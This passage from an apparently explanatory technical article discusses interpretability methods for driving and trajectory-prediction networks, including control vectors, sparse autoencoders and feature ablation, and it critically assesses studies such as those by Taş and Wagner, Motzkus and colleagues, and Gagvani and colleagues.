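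Control vectors test this by changing the hidden state. Taş and Wagner subtracted the hidden states of slow agents from those of fast ones and extracted the main direction of the differences, $v$. They then added it to the hidden state $h$ with an adjustable strength $\tau$ and let the predictor carry on from there:

$$h' = h + \tau v$$

The predicted speed changed almost in proportion to $\tau$, with a correlation of 0.988 for changes of up to 50% in either direction. Refining the vector with a sparse autoencoder raised the correlation slightly, to 0.993. With the refined vector, a strength of −50 cut the speed by about half. The predictions stayed realistic. In one scene, raising the speed of a car that was about to turn right also changed its route to one that fitted the lanes.

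Taş and Wagner also tried the vector on recordings in which they had halved the future speeds by stretching the first half of each true path over the full time. RedMotion's minADE was 3.27 metres without the vector and 1.17 metres with it at a strength of −50. This shows that the vector controls speed reliably, but not that editing the hidden state is the best way to do it. Stretching the ordinary predictions in the same way might have worked just as well.

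The labels on the vectors are less reliable than their effects. The speed vector is only 11.5 degrees from the acceleration vector and 10.9 degrees from the vector meant to turn a pedestrian into a vehicle. Two random directions in the 128-dimensional space used here would be about 90 degrees apart. Taş and Wagner expected some similarity, because all three changes go with faster motion. But someone who added the "vehicle" vector and saw the agent speed up could wrongly conclude that the predictor had reclassified the agent.

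The direction vector had side effects too. When Taş and Wagner used it to push a left-turning car strongly to the right, the predicted car stopped instead of turning right. They suggest that the push cancelled out the left turn in the car's recorded past, leaving what looked like a stationary car.

The good results for speed also depend on the examples used to build the vector. The correlation was 0.993 when slow agents were defined as those below 25 km/h, but it fell to 0.355 when they were defined as those travelling at 25 to 50 km/h. On another dataset, Argoverse 2, the probe was right only 75.3% of the time, and the correlation for the unrefined vector was 0.877.

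### Features without labels

Probes and control vectors can only find properties that the researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state $x$ as a long list of feature activations $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

$$z = \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

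ReLU sets negative values to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest. Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ so that $\hat{x}$ is as close to $x$ as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, each will ideally represent one recognisable thing, such as a left turn.

Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, trained an autoencoder on a small version of Wayformer. The autoencoder had room for 49,152 features, of which at most 128 could be active per scene. Only 26,999 were ever active. They interpreted features by looking at the scenes that activated them most. One feature seemed to represent a slight right turn along a lane, and another seemed to represent dense traffic. A third responded to a single recorded situation, which suggests that the autoencoder had memorised part of its data. Some features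 had no clear meaning.

The scenes that most activated feature 6958 were all left turns. When Motzkus and colleagues raised its activation in randomly chosen scenes, the predicted paths swung left. Across the whole dataset, changing this feature moved the predictions much more than changing any other individual feature they tested. This comparison measured only how far the predictions moved, so the evidence that they moved left comes from the pictures.

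The paths swung left regardless of the scene, so the amplified feature may have overridden the road map. A street without a left turn might never activate the feature so strongly. In that case the hidden state is off-distribution, much like an image with a black patch in it. The autoencoder also introduces error, since replacing the hidden state with its reconstruction alone put the closest new path an average of 26 centimetres from the original top prediction.

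### What a feature does in an ordinary scene

Internal features can show how a network combines information, which a map of the input can't. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studies GTRS, a driving network that gives each candidate path separate scores for collisions, progress and obeying traffic lights, among other things. Features that respond to a car ahead also affected the traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard think the network learned this because cars often stop close together at lights. A heat map could highlight the car ahead, but it couldn't show that the network was treating the car as a sign of a red light. A heat map also can't easily show a feature for lighting or weather, because these have no particular place in the image.

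Even if editing a feature changes the predicted path, the network may not normally rely on that feature. Suppose a path's shift to the left is $5A + B$ metres, where $A$ and $B$ are the activations of two features. In an ordinary left turn, $A$ is 0 and $B$ is 3, so $B$ accounts for the whole shift. Raising $A$ to 1 would add 5 metres, and a researcher who tried only that edit would wrongly credit the first feature with the turn.

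A feature can also be active without supporting the chosen path. In one scene that Motzkus and Bernhard analysed, a feature for the yellow markings found at left turns was highly active but counted against the chosen path, which went straight.

Switching a feature off is a better test of whether the network needs it. When Motzkus and Bernhard set three suspicious features to zero, GTRS's overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 without the autoencoder. The car stayed on the road more often but made less progress. The three features evidently affected ordinary predictions, but the size of the gain is hard to judge without switching off three random features for comparison. The score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552 when only the autoencoder's size and the number of active features were changed.

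Gagvani and colleagues compared image edits with feature edits in the same network, which plans a path from a single camera. They changed green lights to red and added stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded how much each feature's activation changed. Separately, they amplified each feature and measured the change in braking. If the network brakes for a red light through certain features, the features that become more active when the light turns red should also cause braking when amplified.

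The directions matched in 61% of cases, versus 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. This agreement, which Gagvani and colleagues describe as consistently positive, is far too weak to identify the features behind a particular stop. Part of the mismatch may arise because they amplified each feature in the scenes where it was naturally most active, which needn't resemble the edited scenes. A more direct test would keep the red light in the image but set the features that responded to it to the values they have when the light is green. If the car then drove on, those features carried the information that made it stop.
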